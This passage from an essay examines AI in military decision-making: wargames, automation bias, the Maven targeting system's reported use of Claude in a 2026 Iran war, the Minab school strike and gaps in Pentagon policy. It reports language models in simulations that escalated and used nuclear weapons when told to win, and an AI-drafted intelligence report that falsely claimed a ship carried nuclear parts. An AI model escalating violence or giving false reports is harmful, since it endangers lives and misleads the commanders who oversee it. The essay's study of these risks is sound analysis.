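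In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The designers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew knew how to use it, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. In the second round, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and its response affected the teams' choices.

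The first result is worrying if it means officials will not be more cautious when a weapon is less reliable. The second suggests that a rival's reaction to an accident matters a great deal. Teams that started with restraint still chose aggressive responses about 65 percent of the time after the misfire, compared with 94 percent for teams that started aggressively.

Keating joined a group of players advising President Xi in a version that Hoover ran in autumn 2025. A Chinese commander asked to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. It had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group allowed it only if a person gave the final order to fire. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and China and the United States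 came close to war.

The script included the malfunction, so the game does not show that human approval fails to prevent accidents. The players' choices are more informative, and they count against Scharre's premise that the pressure for speed will take people out of the loop. However, a commander whose ships are under fire might decide differently from players in a Washington conference room.

### Language models as players

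Researchers have also had language models play these games. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that models acting on their own tended to escalate and could start arms races. Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the human teams did. But their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results.

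Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that AI models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of simulations. League and Dawson, analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected the same result from their own wargame. The game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border.

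At first the models set their own goals, and they made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

This suggests that a model's instructions may matter more than any general tendency to escalate. The evidence is thin, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Payne also gave the models goals and a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson at first gave them no goals and let them describe any move. Either difference could explain why their models escalated less. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that the text models learn from contains far more about coercion than about calming a crisis, which could also cause escalation.

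More runs would help separate these explanations, but running one model a thousand times would only measure that model's biases more precisely. League and Dawson propose several hundred runs in which researchers vary the goals and the move format separately, followed by tests on other models.

Commanders who ask models for advice should test them with the orders the models will actually receive. Military orders usually contain an objective, and an order to win is close to the instruction that set off nuclear use in League and Dawson's game. Adding a request for restraint may not be enough. When Lamparth and colleagues gave the oldest of their models the president's priorities, it fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The two newer models did not fire more often when given the same priorities.

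The models in Payne's games played the governments themselves, with no human leader to overrule them, so his 95 percent figure does not estimate how often a commander with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. An adviser can also cause escalation by getting a fact wrong, without recommending an attack. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts CNN's reporting that in spring 2026 a US Special Operations Command analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

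## Automation bias when people approve targets proposed by AI

A commander who must approve every strike can stop a mistaken one only by noticing the mistake, and automation bias makes that less likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that people's tendency to over-rely on machines can cause accidents and inadvertent escalation. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

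### Bias, haste and the triage trap

Suppose the software in the earlier example has labelled the vehicle under the trees as a missile launcher, but it is really a bus, and one drone image shows passengers getting off.

A commander who sees that image and approves the strike anyway, because the software is usually right, shows automation bias. A commander with one minute to decide may never open the image because there is too little time. But if the software filters out the image and shows only a box marked "launcher", even a sceptical commander with an hour to decide has nothing to check the label against. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) calls this last failure, in which software determines which options reach the commander, the "triage trap".

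Training can make people more sceptical of software, and adding reviewers can give each one more time. Neither helps if the alternative never appears on the screen, so Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants military doctrine to require software to show competing explanations and its own uncertainty, even when this takes longer.

Automation bias is harder to distinguish from haste in real cases. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. If the officers were right, haste may explain their approvals better than automation bias does, because a reviewer with 20 seconds has hardly any chance to find contrary evidence.

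### Patriot and Petrov

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

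Talbert writes that Patriot crews trusted the automated classifications over contradictory human observations. This is automation bias rather than the triage trap, because the crews could see the conflicting evidence. It was not the only cause. British investigators found that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The crew also believed a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting looked dangerous.

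On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when early-warning satellites indicated one American missile launch, then four more. He had only a few minutes to assess the warning, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

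Petrov distrusted the computer's report because he knew things it did not contain. An officer reviewing the six-hundredth building on a target list seldom has comparable grounds for doubt, since nothing about a building's coordinates looks implausible. Petrov also took a risk. If the attack had been real, his report would have deprived Soviet leaders of some of their few minutes of warning, so a general rule of distrusting machines would be no safer than a rule of trusting them.

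### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI changes reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI, whose competence the researchers described as higher or lower, and could then change their answers.

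People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore increase staff's trust in it before they learn to be careful. That matters for Maven, which has many new users.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to judge whether each showed enemies or civilians, then decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so the experiment directly measured deference to its advice. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

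Both experiments used members of the public, whose mistakes could not kill anyone. Officers might check more carefully because they have training and answer for their mistakes, or less carefully because they are tired and under pressure. Experience offers some reassurance, but experienced people may still be prone to automation bias. In the Hoover Institution's Taiwan games, the experts' advice did not detectably depend on the weapon's accuracy.

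Analysts sometimes catch a machine's errors. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The software had given that camera's feed a lower priority. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst caught the error because a second source gave a reason to look and the original footage was still available.

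### Two illustrations: review time and missed errors

A reviewer who had to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

Real headquarters have more people, and ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes per target. If staff had also checked 900 of the targets before the war, the ten teams would have 2.4 hours for each of the other 100. A high daily total therefore does not prove that the checks were hasty. However, the calculation assumes that the earlier checks are still valid, and an old file may not show a school that opened after the check.

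For the second illustration, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through. One who has come to trust the software and catches only 20 percent lets 40 through.

Better software can lead to more mistaken strikes if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose 50 of every thousand recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 10 mistaken strikes go ahead. If the software improves until only 25 are wrong, but the reviewer's catch rate drops to 20 percent, 20 go ahead. At that lower catch rate, the software would have to cut its errors to 12.5 per thousand to bring mistaken strikes back to 10. With five errors per thousand, there would be fewer mistaken strikes than at the start even if the reviewer caught none.

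These rates are invented, and good public figures for Maven are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Those figures are old, and they measure how often objects were correctly identified, not how many proposed targets were unlawful or mistaken.

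### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It puts the pace at more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven also identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated plans of attack (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

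That morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later described to Bloomberg a chain of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's software.

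Three explanations for the mistake are easy to run together:

- Outdated intelligence. US databases listed the site as part of a military compound. Walls had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. These details come from a summary of Bloomberg's report by micaherfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The Decoder also reports the missed note.

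- Haste. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

- Over-reliance. In the newsletter's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. This would be an error of omission. The staff did not trust a label over a picture of a school; they trusted the software to tell them if something was wrong.

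Outdated intelligence best explains how the school became a target, though haste and over-reliance help explain why nobody removed it. If the file had been accurate, even a rushed and trusting reviewer would probably not have been asked to approve a school as a target. Staff cuts eliminated another chance to catch the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

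Some writers reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who thought the compound came from a list people had compiled over decades. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, might have found the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Albergotti is persuasive about the origin of the error, but that article appeared six months before Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to catch bad data. Even if the original mistake was human, the people who approved the target may still have trusted Maven too much.

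### Responses from the companies and the Pentagon

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies people have missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch.

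According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target.

The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. A US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault by mid-March (Michigan Public, 2026). *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. An official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*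 (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not guarantee control when AI recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### How a mistaken strike could escalate a crisis

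A mistake like the strike on Minab would be more dangerous in a war with China because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons. Suppose an old file lists a building as a naval headquarters, but the building now controls part of China's nuclear force. A US officer approves a strike on it. Leaders in Beijing see a precise hit on a sensitive site and assume the United States meant it. They respond to this accidental escalation with a deliberate one, attacking an American base. Washington has not yet discovered its mistake and sees the attack as unprovoked.

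Software could repeat such an accident, which would make it look more deliberate to the country under attack. A tired analyst may misread one building, but a flaw in a shared database or program could put several similar buildings on the same night's target list.

The closest precedent is the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, which did not lead to war. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a B-2 bomber hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. Databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

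Crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military talks. Many Chinese people never believed the bombing was a mistake. But NATO admitted the error within a day, President Clinton apologised, and the United States later paid compensation. China was not fighting in the war and was much weaker than the United States, so it had little reason to retaliate by force.

Belgrade shows that governments can contain a terrible mistake, given time and an explanation. A fast campaign against China would leave diplomats less time, and Minab raises doubts about whether the United States would promptly explain a mistake. Associated Press (2026) reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, yet more than 120 days later the administration had not directly accepted blame. A nuclear rival left without an explanation for that long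 would have to guess at American intentions.

### The gap in Pentagon policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets. The policy therefore applies to a missile that selects its own target but not to a program that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve.

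The law of war still applies to those strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The rule requiring such precautions does not state how long a person must look at a target or what evidence they must see.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that it names one accountable person for each engagement, requires operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and requires the software's reasoning to be open to later inspection. Congress could go further and put a minimum of human involvement into law, which a defence secretary could not simply rewrite. It took a step in that direction for nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's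 decision on their use.

Kahn doubts that a human in the loop provides much safety. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better and pilots' corrections make crashes more likely. Similarly, a mandatory human check could add errors where software is more accurate. The delay it causes can also be deadly, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

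These are good arguments against a uniform rule, but they are weaker for targets that will not move. Talbert would let machines act at full speed in missile defence but would slow down deliberate strikes, where legality and escalation matter most. The extra staff would be affordable. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even at 5,000 targets a day, the Pentagon would need about 104 reviewers.

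Policy in 2026 has mostly moved towards speed. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the demand for rapid deployment. It also called for reliable, controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to that goal. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Tucker (2026) discusses in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*.

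A minimum review time would not be enough by itself, because an officer who spent ten minutes with the old file on Minab would still have seen a military compound. Talbert suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's confidence score, and explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. Both steps would discourage automatic approval, though Talbert accepts that busy units could come to treat them as a formality. A useful rule would also require the reviewer to check a recent image, a search of public maps and any analyst's note that contradicts the file. Software can gather this evidence in seconds, so the officer could spend the ten minutes examining it.
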